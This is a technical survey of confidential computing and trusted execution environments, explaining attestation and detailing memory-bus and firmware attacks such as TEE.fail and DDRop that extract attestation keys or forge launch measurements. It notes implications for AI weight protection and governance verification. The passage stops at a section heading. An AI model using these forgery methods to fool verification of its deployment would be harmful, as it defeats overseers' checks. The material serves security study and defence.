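# Attacks on confidential computing: how trusted execution environments fail and what that means for verification

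## What confidential computing protects and how it is checked from afar

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that hide a program's data from whoever runs the machine and let a remote party check which program the machine is running. Intel and AMD build these features into their server chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out machines that have them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by doing the computation inside a hardware-based environment whose state outsiders can verify. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for private AI services from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, uses this definition.

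Encryption already protects data at rest on a disk and in transit over a network, but usually not data in use, because a processor normally needs data unencrypted to compute on it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for work on the scale of AI. On a rented machine, the unencrypted data is exposed to the host, meaning the machine's operator and all the software the operator controls. The most powerful piece of that software is the hypervisor, which creates and schedules the virtual machines that customers rent. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's memory and registers, and so can a rogue administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Cloud companies respond with background checks, access audits and network segmentation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe these in *AMD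 SEV-SNP* as administrative controls, which leave the underlying access in place.

### How the hardware closes the gap

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from all other software on the machine, including the host's. When software outside the TEE tries to access protected memory, the processor blocks the attempt or returns meaningless data. Data stays unencrypted in registers and caches inside the chip package, so programs run at close to normal speed. An engine in the memory controller encrypts data before it leaves the package for the memory modules, using a key that no software can read. A host that dumps the memory gets ciphertext, but the encryption protects less well against someone who can monitor the memory wiring.

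Secrecy alone would not help a customer who cannot tell whether the TEE exists, or whether the right program is inside it. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE at launch. AMD's version shows how. The host hands over the initial memory one page at a time, and for each page the hardware computes a new running value *d* from the previous one:

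*d*(new) = SHA-384( *d*(old), SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions )

SHA-384 is a standard hash function, which reduces any input to a 384-bit fingerprint. Each hash feeds into the next, so the final value changes if a single byte differs or if the same pages are loaded in another order or at other addresses. Anyone with the same software can compute the expected value beforehand, provided the build is reproducible to the byte, since even a timestamp left in a file can change the result.

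To let a remote party trust the measurement, the manufacturer burns a secret into each chip and uses a chain of certificates to vouch for the attestation key, a signing key that depends on that secret. The hardware uses this key to sign an attestation, a report that gives the remote party the measurement and the firmware versions.

A customer still has to trust the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. On an ordinary cloud machine, the TCB includes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the provider's management tools. A TEE shrinks it to the manufacturer's chip and firmware and the software that the user puts inside, two parts that the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, treats separately. The customer then has to trust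 fewer parties but relies heavily on one chip company.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel released Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. SGX protects a program, or part of one, in a region called an enclave. (Many writers use "enclave" loosely for any TEE.) The programmer splits the application into a trusted part, which runs in encrypted memory, and an untrusted part, which handles calls to the operating system and passes data across a narrow interface. This leaves little trusted code to review, but applications must be rewritten. ANSSI lists poor performance on memory-intensive work and missing support for graphics processors among the drawbacks. Some frameworks avoid the rewriting by running a whole application inside an enclave, but this restores much of the code that must be reviewed.

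A confidential virtual machine (CVM) protects an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. Customers can move existing software into a CVM without changing its source code, and most new development is moving toward CVMs. However, the trusted computing base (TCB) is larger because it includes the whole guest operating system.

Intel implements CVMs with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Its central component is the TDX module, software that Intel writes and signs and that runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot access. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023), the hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to each CVM, but it must call the module to build, start or dismantle one. The module controls the CVM's encryption key and the translation of its private addresses. It also saves and clears the processor's registers at each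 switch between the CVM and the host. The module needs a lot of code, and the amount is growing. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to version 1.0, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel.

AMD developed its current design, SEV-SNP, in stages. The first version of Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypted a virtual machine's memory but let the host read its registers whenever the machine paused. The second version encrypted the registers too. In both versions, the host could still corrupt the virtual machine's computation without reading any of its data, by moving encrypted pages around or restoring old copies. SEV-SNP adds protection against this.

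The secure processor (PSP or ASP in AMD's documents) is a small, separate processor on the same chip that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. It generates each CVM's memory key, computes the measurement and signs the reports. The hypervisor can send it commands but cannot read its internal state.

The Reverse Map Table (RMP) protects guests against shuffled pages. To manage memory, a hypervisor must control which physical page backs each guest address. For every 4-kilobyte page, the RMP records who owns the page, the guest address where it belongs, and whether the guest has accepted it. Suppose a guest stores a secret at address A and the hypervisor tries to put a different page there. The hypervisor must first enter the new page in the RMP, and the processor clears the "accepted" mark whenever an entry changes. The guest's next read then raises an exception, and a correctly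 written guest shuts down. According to Asad and colleagues, a guest that reads a private page therefore gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception. This guarantee assumes that the RMP's own contents are sound, but the RMP is stored in the same external memory as everything else.

### One check from start to finish

A client might keep encrypted records in cloud storage and rent a CVM on an AMD chip to process them. The host loads the program image in readable form, so the client puts no secrets in it and withholds the decryption key until after checking the attestation evidence.

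The client starts by sending the CVM a long random number that it has never used before. The CVM creates a new public and private key pair and hashes the public key together with the random number. It sends the hash to the secure processor in a request encrypted with a key that the host does not have. The secure processor puts the hash in a 64-byte field that each report reserves for data chosen by the CVM. It adds the measurement, the firmware versions and some settings, signs the result, and returns a report of about one kilobyte. The CVM forwards the report and its public key to the client. All these messages pass through the host, which can block them, but any change to the report would invalidate the signature.

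The client now makes five checks.

1. It follows the certificate chain, from AMD's root key through a key for the processor family to the attestation key of this one chip, and looks for revoked certificates. It should compare the root with a copy of its own, since a root fetched over the network might be a fake. A pass proves that AMD vouches for the key as belonging to a genuine chip. It does not show where the chip is, or who can get at it with tools.

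2. It verifies the signature on the report. A pass proves that someone holding the attestation key signed exactly these bytes. Whether that someone was the secure processor depends on the key never having left the chip, and on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips researchers have extracted the secret from which the keys derive.

3. It recomputes the hash of the random number and the public key. A match proves that the report is new, not a recording of an old one, and ties the public key to the CVM that the report describes. The client is still relying on the program inside to keep the private key to itself.

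4. It compares the measurement with the value it worked out beforehand. A match proves which bytes the host loaded at launch, and nothing about their quality. A program with a back door gets a perfectly accurate measurement. Files that the CVM opens later, or code that it downloads, do not appear in the launch measurement at all unless the measured software checks them in turn.

5. It reads the firmware versions and settings. The versions must reach the client's minimum, and debug mode, which opens a TEE to outside inspection, must be off. A pass proves that the machine has the fixes for the bugs the client knows about.

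The review by Swidowski and colleagues shows why the version check matters. They found a flaw in the TDX module that lets a hypervisor fully compromise a CVM, and Intel has since released corrected versions. A client that accepted any validly signed report without checking the version could keep sending secrets to machines that still have the flaw. The check does not protect against bugs that nobody has reported yet.

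If all five checks pass, the client encrypts the records' decryption key with the CVM's public key and sends it to the CVM. Only the CVM can decrypt that key and use it to read the records. In practice, a key-management service usually does this automatically. ANSSI says the provider of the secrets must release nothing until the attestation succeeds, and advises against leaving that job to the cloud company whose machine is being checked.

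On Intel hardware, the exchange looks much the same to the client. The TDX module writes the report, and an SGX enclave supplied by Intel checks it and signs it with the attestation key. SGX is therefore part of the TCB of every TDX machine that uses attestation. Intel's signed report can also record more of what happens after launch. *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in public-cloud CVMs, describes one field that holds the launch measurement and four registers that the guest's firmware can extend as it loads more software.

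The five checks leave some gaps on either make of chip. The report describes the CVM as it was launched, so it still looks valid after a later break-in. An attacker who gets into the guest before it requests a report could make the report commit to the attacker's own public key. The checks also do not establish where the machine is, because a genuine chip can produce an equally valid report in a locked data centre or on an attacker's workbench. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) therefore proposes combining Intel's checks with evidence about the environment in which the machine operates.

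### What the vendors promise

ANSSI sorts attackers into four kinds: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator of the host, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The vendors' standard threat model covers tenants and administrators. It excludes manufacturers and most physical attacks.

The designers assume that an attacker controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). Such an attacker can interrupt the guest at any moment, feed it false data from fake devices, and call the TDX module's functions in any order with any input. Even then, the guest's data should stay secret and unaltered. Neither Intel nor AMD promises availability, since a host can always switch the machine off.

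In return, the customer has to trust that the chip company's chips contain no back doors, its root keys stay secret, and its firmware has no exploitable bugs. Outsiders can inspect some of this. For example, Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module, but Cheng and colleagues observe that customers must still take Intel's word that the signed version matches the published one. Customers also have to trust their own software, because a TEE doesn't fix flaws in it.

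Customers are also largely responsible for protecting against side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or cache use, from which an attacker can infer secrets. After researchers showed how a host can trace which parts of memory a TDX machine accesses, AMD classed the techniques as known and outside the SEV-SNP threat model in its *TDXRay* bulletin. It advised developers to write code whose timing does not depend on secrets.

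The exclusion of physical attacks has caused the most argument. Encrypted memory protects against a thief who pulls out a memory module and reads it elsewhere, but vendors promise much less against an attacker who stays connected to a running machine. Intel (2026) rates its protection of secrecy against physical attack as partial and says it has none against the replay of old data. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads encrypted traffic on current DDR5 memory through an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot. Intel left its earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged in its *TEE.fail* (2025) notice, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. In a statement on earlier attacks of this type, Intel (2025) put the responsibility on customers, who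 "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, grants that the attacks need physical access but replies that "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is wrong about the vendors' documents, and Intel can point to a 2021 paper that states the limit on physical protection, but it seems closer to what buyers believe they are getting. RAND's guide to AI security, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which the chip makers' own statements contradict. The vendors' threat model also has an internal tension. Asad and colleagues point out that in most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building.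 The customer is therefore supposed to trust that company with the hardware while distrusting it as the software's operator.

That position is workable against a rogue employee with a password or an intruder on the network, but much less so against the company's own management. ANSSI similarly recommends CVMs as an extra layer of defence, but considers the technology too weak to stop targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. It tells users who distrust their provider to find another one or use their own hardware.

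People rely on confidential computing anyway, for increasingly sensitive work. Cloud customers use it to process regulated data on rented machines. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil use it to run private AI services, in which the user's device checks an attestation before sending a prompt, and recent GPUs can be included in the protected area. AI developers see it as a way to place a model on someone else's servers without revealing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. For the models whose theft would be most dangerous, a 2024 RAND study cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic strongly recommends confidential computing, provided that the TEE resists physical attack, which vendors decline to promise. Some proposals would also use it to verify agreements on AI. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that an auditor, like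 the user's device, could request an attestation and learn that a data centre runs an approved model with the required safeguards, without seeing users' data. In such a check, the prover is the party whose computing is examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it. Under a treaty, the prover may be a state that keeps the chips in its own buildings and can spend as much time and equipment on them as it chooses.

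## Attacks on the wires between processor and memory

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into slots beside the processor. TEE data that doesn't fit in the processor's caches travels to those modules over the memory bus, a set of wires that anyone who opens the case can reach. The processor encrypts the data first, but the encryption in today's server chips is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor accepts an old copy of the data in place of the latest one. Between December 2024 and September 2026, university teams built five working attacks that exploit these weaknesses, each using at most $1,000 of equipment.

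### Why the same value always looks the same

Intel's server chips encrypt memory with a scheme called AES-XTS, and AMD's use a close relative, AES-XEX. Both build on AES, the standard cipher, which turns one 16-byte block into another under a secret key. They also mix in a tweak, a value that depends on the block's location. In simplified form, XTS encrypts data *P* at physical address *A* like this:

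*T* = AES(*K*₂, *A*)

*C* = AES(*K*₁, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

*K*₁ and *K*₂ are secret keys, *T* is the tweak, *C* is the ciphertext that crosses the wires, and ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The tweak makes the same data produce different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formulas changes over time, so identical data at the same physical address yields the same ciphertext for as long as the keys stay the same (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

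Suppose a program writes four values in turn (the ciphertexts here are invented):

| Step | Value written | Address | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4096 | 7c1e… |
| 2 | 1 | 4096 | b390… |
| 3 | 0 | 4096 | 7c1e… |
| 4 | 0 | 8192 | 25d8… |

Someone watching the bus can tell that steps 1 and 3 wrote the same value. If they already know what the program wrote at step 1, they also learn what it wrote at step 3, without needing the key. With enough known values, they can build a dictionary that translates ciphertexts back into data. This works when a program handles one of a few possible values, as cryptographic code often does. It doesn't work on data that could be anything, because a random 16-byte block almost never repeats.

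### Why old data still decrypts

If an attacker records a ciphertext and later puts it back at the same address, it decrypts to the old data. Suppose a program stores "access allowed" and later overwrites it with "access withdrawn". An attacker who puts back the earlier ciphertext restores the permission, without needing the key or knowing what the data means.

A processor can store a message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that depends on a secret key, beside each piece of data. The MAC lets the processor detect ciphertext that an attacker has made up, but not old ciphertext replayed with its old MAC, because the two still match. To detect stale data, the processor has to store something that the attacker cannot roll back.

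The first version of SGX kept a counter for each small block of protected memory. It increased the counter at every write and used it in the encryption, so the same value produced a new ciphertext each time. The chip had no room for all the counters, so most were stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker could have rolled back the data, its MAC and its counter together. To prevent this, Intel arranged the counters in a tree. Each group of counters in memory had a parent counter one level up, which changed whenever the group changed and which the processor used to check the group. The top counters stayed on the chip, where an attacker on the bus could not change them. An old value anywhere in memory then failed to match the level above it.

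This protection took up memory and slowed reads. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in March 2021, describes two ways to make the tree cover more memory. One is to store more top counters on the chip, which increases coverage only in proportion to the added storage. The other is to add a level to the tree, which multiplies coverage by eight, but the extra counters take up memory, and the processor has to fetch them before it can trust what it reads. Intel wanted to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, according to a poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) on the TEE.fail attack. That increase, a factor of about 2,000, would take four more levels, so a read that missed the caches could need four more trips to memory, although caching the counters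 could avoid some of them.

Customers had meanwhile started to put whole applications into enclaves, which needed larger protected areas. Intel dropped the tree on its server chips. Johnson and colleagues write that protection then adds only a small delay to each memory operation. They say the new design still provides confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attackers, but only confidentiality against hardware attackers. A footnote limits even that to an adversary who sees the ciphertext once "and not while the system is changing the data", so the guarantee does not cover an interposer on a running machine.

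AMD and Arm made similar choices. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) compares five designs, and only the original SGX has memory encryption that provides confidentiality, integrity and freshness. TDX's encryption provides confidentiality and integrity, while the server version of SGX, SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA have encryption that provides only confidentiality. SEV-SNP is also designed to protect integrity, but it does so through the access checks of the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which depend on the memory modules working correctly.

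### The price of an interposer

For years, the main reason not to worry about attacks on the memory bus was that they looked expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone watching the bus can learn which data a program uses and when, without breaking the encryption, because the addresses travel unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues cite this paper for an estimate of around $170,000 for an interposer set-up, and call such figures vastly overestimated. Their own set-up cost under $1,000, using second-hand laboratory equipment. The parts for DDRop, the newest attack, cost $159.

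| Attack | Published | Equipment | Demonstrated on | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | about $10 | SEV-SNP | A memory module overstates its size |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | about $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | An interposer redirects addresses |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | under $1,000 | SGX, DDR4 | An interposer records traffic |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | An interposer records traffic |
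| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | An interposer suppresses writes |

These prices are not quite comparable, because the DDRop figure is for one unit from a batch of ten and leaves out research and assembly labour. Prices also didn't fall steadily, since BadRAM is both the cheapest and the oldest of the five attacks. Capability changed more than price. In 2024 a small sum bought an attack that a firmware update could block, and by 2026 it bought a device that changes the contents of memory on current servers at full speed.

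All five attacks also need control of the host's software, which the vendors' threat model already grants the attacker.

### Two addresses for one memory cell

Processors control access to memory by address. The RMP, for example, has one entry for each page address. This works only if each memory cell has a single address. If two addresses lead to the same cell, they are called aliases, and a host that the processor bars from one address can reach the cell through the other.

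The SGX tree used to catch any change made through an alias, so Intel needed replacements when it removed the tree. Johnson and colleagues describe two. The first is a mark on each protected line of memory, which the processor stores in one of the spare bits that server modules carry for error correction. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value instead of ciphertext. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The mark cannot help when both aliases lie inside the protected region, because both accesses then look legitimate. The second replacement is a search for such aliases by trusted firmware. It runs once, at start-up, because the engineers found no hardware they could add to detect these aliases on a running machine.

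AMD's SEV-SNP had no such search when the BadRAM team, from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham, examined it. Every memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size to the processor at start-up. As SecurityWeek reported, the attack uses a module that reports the wrong size. The processor then sends addresses with one more bit than the module can use, and the module ignores the extra bit, so each memory cell has two addresses. The attacker needs about $10 of equipment and one-time access to the module, and does the rest in software.

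The team used the aliases to break attestation. AMD's secure processor keeps each guest's measurement in a page of ordinary memory. The page is encrypted, and an RMP entry stops the hypervisor from writing to it. The attacker first launches the genuine virtual machine and copies its encrypted measurement through an alias. The attacker then launches a doctored virtual machine and replaces its encrypted measurement with the recorded one. The secure processor decrypts the old measurement and signs a report that attributes it to the doctored machine. The attack works without breaking the encryption because the design assumed that nobody could put old ciphertext back.

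AMD responded with firmware that searches for aliases at start-up. According to Asad and colleagues, attestation reports now show whether the search was completed. De Meulemeester and colleagues pointed out in their BadRAM talk that such a search could miss an alias that appears after it has finished.

Battering RAM creates that kind of alias. Its interposer passes addresses through unchanged while the machine starts, so the search finds nothing. Later, the attacker triggers switches on the board that alter the addresses on their way to the module. Intel credits the work to De Meulemeester, Oswald, Verbauwhede and Van Bulck, of KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and confirms that it gave them arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory, including attestation keys.

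The damage on SGX is this severe because all enclaves on a machine share one memory key. An attacker can run their own enclave, alias its memory to a victim's, and have the processor decrypt the victim's data. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so an alias between two of them yields only unreadable data, but the attacker can still record and replay ciphertext. AMD acknowledges in its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, that the method may compromise both the confidentiality and the integrity of guests.

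The attacker must insert the interposer by hand. KU Leuven (2025) suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could do this and that the attack leaves no trace. The researchers told AMD and Intel in February 2025, and neither has fixed the affected machines. AMD plans no mitigation. Intel declined to list the problem in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and recommended an optional setting, cryptographic integrity, which adds a MAC to memory. That setting is available only on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but Intel (2025) says in a later notice that Battering RAM affected third-generation Xeons. Owners of those machines would therefore have to buy newer servers to follow the advice.

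### Stealing keys by listening

WireTap and TEE.fail, both built by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, rely on the dictionary method and change nothing in memory. They target enclaves that sign data, because a single exposed signature can be enough to reveal the signing key.

The algorithm, ECDSA, starts each signature by choosing a secret number *k* and multiplying a point on an elliptic curve by it. Fast programs process *k* a few bits at a time. They first compute a table of small multiples of the point, then look up one entry for each group of bits. With groups of four bits, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. The point is public, so anyone can compute the entries. The attacker assembles a dictionary of the 16 ciphertexts, watches which one the program uses in each lookup, and so learns four bits of *k* at a time.

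The finished signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*h* + *r d*) mod *n*

Here *h* is the hash of the signed message, *n* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Only *k* and *d* are secret, so an attacker who has *k* can rearrange the equation and solve for the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹ (*s k* − *h*) mod *n*

Code with secret-independent timing, AMD's advice against side channels, does not help here, because the attacker recognises the values themselves.

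WireTap came first and worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team extracted the machine's SGX attestation key. Anyone with that key can sign reports for enclaves that don't exist. The team tested the attack on four blockchain networks that admit strangers' computers based on an attestation. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they joined the test network of Secret Network, which runs contracts on encrypted data, and received the seed used to derive the network's keys. They concluded that such networks should stop giving trusted status to arbitrary newcomers. Intel took the same position as it did on Battering RAM.

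#### TEE.fail

TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 memory, and therefore to TDX. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon machines and AMD machines with Zen 5 processors. Their interposer could monitor only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least 16 for SGX or TDX to work. The team therefore worked out how the processor spreads addresses over the modules and changed the host's operating system so that the target data landed on the monitored channel. They also had to push data out of the caches, since a value that stays inside the processor never crosses the bus, and pause the enclave at the right moments. An attacker who controls the host can take all of these steps.

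On Intel machines, SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one enclave, which Intel writes and signs. This enclave vouches for the machine's attestation keys using a certification key, for which Intel issues a certificate. The researchers extracted this certification key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its highest level. They could then certify attestation keys they had created themselves and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. Such a report would pass all of a client's checks even with no TEE running. The forum post says the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed at the highest level. It puts the time needed at about 15 minutes, while a news report quoted by Schneier says three.

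Chuang and colleagues went on to test what the forged reports and stolen keys would do to real software:

- BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions without letting the operators exploit what they see. The team extracted configuration secrets and showed that a malicious operator could trade ahead of users undetected.
- dstack, from Phala Network, runs packaged applications inside TDX. The team broke its guarantees for every application that relies on it. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran a notebook service and a chat interface for a language model with no protection whatsoever. Both passed as confidential GPU workloads. (How the reports of the processor and the GPU fit together is a matter for the section on GPUs.)
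- On Secret Network, they left the certification key aside and read a node's own private key straight out of its enclave. That key gave them the network's master key, which unlocks all its contracts.

Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production instance in a laboratory. The live system admits only operators in approved clouds and also checks their network addresses, so a forged report alone would not get an attacker in. Nobody has shown that the forged reports let an outsider into the live system, but these safeguards are there to make up for what attestation cannot prove. Flashbots says it wants to let anyone join eventually and is working on a way to prove that a machine is in an approved data centre.

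TEE.fail did not extract the attestation key on AMD's SEV-SNP, where the secure processor signs the reports. Sakurai notes that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where someone on the bus can extract them. On SEV-SNP, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM. An attacker with such a key could impersonate the CVM to its clients, which is serious for whoever runs it, but could not use the key to forge reports from machines that don't exist.

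The Zen 5 processors had ciphertext hiding, which AMD introduced to stop hypervisors from reading a guest's encrypted memory. It made no difference because it controls what software can read, and the interposer copies data directly from the wires.

Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. It has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine, so a fix to the engine would require new hardware. Intel's consumer chips kept the older SGX design, with its changing ciphertexts, but Intel has discontinued it in those chips, partly because of its performance. Sakurai concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

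### DDRop: making writes disappear

TEE.fail only reads traffic on the memory bus, and it has to slow the bus down so that old laboratory equipment can keep up, which a careful observer might notice. Battering RAM changes what the processor reads from memory, but its address trick does not work on DDR5, which sends commands in a different format. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that cheap interposers can tamper with memory on the newest servers too. The nine researchers work at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google.

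DDRop uses an interposer, a small board of switches that runs at full DDR5 speed. Memory modules check incoming commands for errors. If a command is faulty, the module discards it and raises an alert so that the processor can resend it. DDRop causes such an error in a write command and blocks the alert, so the old data stays in place and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call this the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data from it.

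An attacker needs brief physical access once, to install the board, and can then run the rest of the attack from software. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this access could come through a rogue technician, tampering during shipment or government compulsion. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software. The team has published the board designs and firmware, so later attackers will not have to repeat the research.

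#### How a missing write becomes control of memory

Dropping a write helps an attacker only if the old contents are useful to them, and TDX's page tables are a good target. These tables translate a CVM's addresses into physical ones, so whoever writes them controls which memory the CVM can reach. TDX therefore has the TDX module manage them, and the processor encrypts them in memory under the key of the CVM they belong to.

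When a CVM needs another page table, the host hands over a page of memory and the module fills it with empty entries. This wipes out whatever the page held before. The attack turns on that step:

1. The attacker runs a CVM of their own and prepares a page whose ciphertext, under that CVM's key, decrypts to page-table entries of the attacker's choosing.
2. The host hands this page to the TDX module as a new page table for the same CVM.
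3. The module writes its empty entries, and the interposer drops those writes.
4. The processor later reads the page, decrypts the old contents with the correct key and follows them as if the module had written them.

The module and the encryption engine both worked correctly, but they relied on memory holding what the processor last wrote there. The researchers report that the method works every time. It lets the attacker's CVM map its memory onto any physical address in the machine, including the structures where TDX keeps its records about each CVM.

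#### Reading a victim's memory

One of those records is the debug flag, which lets the host inspect a CVM. The attacker wants to set this flag on a victim's CVM, but the victim's records are encrypted under the victim's key, which the attacker does not have.

Blind tampering is enough to set the victim's debug flag. The attacker's CVM overwrites the flag, and the processor encrypts that write with the wrong key. When the TDX module decrypts the record with the victim's key, it gets pseudorandom noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the flag to 1. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (½)*ⁿ*, or 7/8 for three attempts.

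Once the flag is on, the hypervisor can use TDX's ordinary debugging functions to copy the victim's memory in plaintext. It then restores the record's original ciphertext, which the processor accepts because it cannot distinguish old ciphertext from new. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status shows no change.

#### Forging a launch measurement

The other demonstration does not require a victim or depend on chance. The attacker launches a CVM containing a back door of their choice. The CVM's records are encrypted under its own key, and the attacker can write to them in plaintext through the corrupted page tables. The attacker replaces the launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the CVM requests a report, the TDX module returns a valid one containing the false measurement.

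In this attack, a genuine chip with current firmware and an uncompromised key attests to a program it never loaded. The measurement matches the value the client expects, and every other check succeeds too. Because the attack doesn't use a stolen key, revoking keys would not stop it. Someone who wants to read a cloud customer's data has to lure the customer to a doctored machine, but a host that wants to misrepresent its own work needs only this attack.

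#### What the stronger mode prevents

TDX has two levels of memory integrity. The default, logical integrity, marks which lines of memory belong to TDX but cannot detect a write made with the wrong key. Cryptographic integrity, which Intel recommended after Battering RAM, adds a MAC to each line.

The MAC defeats the debug attack because, when the attacker's CVM writes to a victim's record, the MAC is made with the wrong key. The processor detects the mismatch instead of accepting the garbled data. The Hacker News confirms that the researchers demonstrated the debug attack and read a victim's memory only in the default mode.

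An attacker can still forge the launch measurement in the stronger mode. The dropped write leaves the old data in place with its old, matching MAC, so the corrupted page table passes the check. The attacker then changes only records under their own CVM's key, and the processor computes a correct MAC for each change. The stronger mode therefore protects a cloud customer's running CVM from this kind of tampering by its neighbours, but it does not protect a remote party that relies on the launch measurement from a host that forges it for its own CVM.

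The same interposer can also make protected software on SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX continue with stale data, although De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to forge attestation only on TDX. They told Intel and AMD about the attack before publishing it. Intel already knew of a similar idea from Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx, two engineers at the security company Fortanix. In its October 2025 statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel thanked them for reporting a potential attack that used an interposer to replay old data. Intel classed that attack, too, as outside the protection its memory encryption offers.

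## Attacks on how the host sets up the machine

Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their security promises, but not attacks that use only the host's own firmware and software. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks of this kind on AMD's SEV-SNP. Four interfere with the chip's internal routing or caching, and one interferes with the initialization of the Reverse Map Table (RMP). Two of the five also use an ordinary graphics card, which a host can install. AMD has issued or scheduled fixes for all five.

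### Why start-up is a weak point

A modern server processor consists of several smaller chips in one package. An internal network, which AMD calls Infinity Fabric, carries data between the cores, the memory controllers and the devices. The network needs rules for which addresses lead to memory and which lead to a device such as a network card. The right rules depend on the motherboard and on what the owner has plugged into it, so AMD lets the BIOS write many of them.

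On an ordinary server this does no harm, since everyone trusts the BIOS. In confidential computing the host controls the BIOS, and SEV-SNP does not verify which BIOS a machine is running. The ETH Zurich team calls attacks on these settings interconnect corruption attacks, or XCA. The team explains on its XCA website that the secure processor sets up every CVM's protections by reading and writing memory, and that those reads and writes travel over a network the adversary can configure.

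Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, worked out AMD's start-up order from open-source code and from experiments with a modified BIOS:

1. The secure processor starts before any of the main cores, running firmware that AMD has signed. It sets up the memory controllers and writes the memory-routing rules. The main cores could not change these rules at any point in the researchers' tests.
2. The secure processor wakes one main core, which runs the BIOS. The BIOS starts the other cores and writes the device-routing rules, which assign ranges of addresses to devices.
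3. The BIOS asks the secure processor to lock the routing settings, reports that it has finished, and hands over to the operating system. Later attempts to change the locked settings have no effect.
4. The hypervisor reserves a stretch of memory for the RMP and asks the secure processor to switch on SEV-SNP.
5. The secure processor checks that the reserved stretch is real memory and does not overlap a device's range. It then writes the first RMP entries, including the ones that stop the hypervisor from writing to the RMP itself. It also switches on the checks that keep devices out of protected memory.
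6. The hypervisor can now launch CVMs. For each one, the secure processor keeps a context page in memory, an encrypted record that holds the launch measurement and a flag that says whether the host may debug the CVM.

The host controls steps 2 and 4 completely. In step 3, the lock meant to restrain the host takes effect only if the host's own BIOS requests it.

Attackers who get past the RMP usually target the context page, because nothing else keeps the hypervisor from overwriting it. They can then corrupt the debug flag, as in DDRop, or copy in the encrypted measurement of a benign program, as in BadRAM.

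### RMPocalypse: a table that has to protect itself

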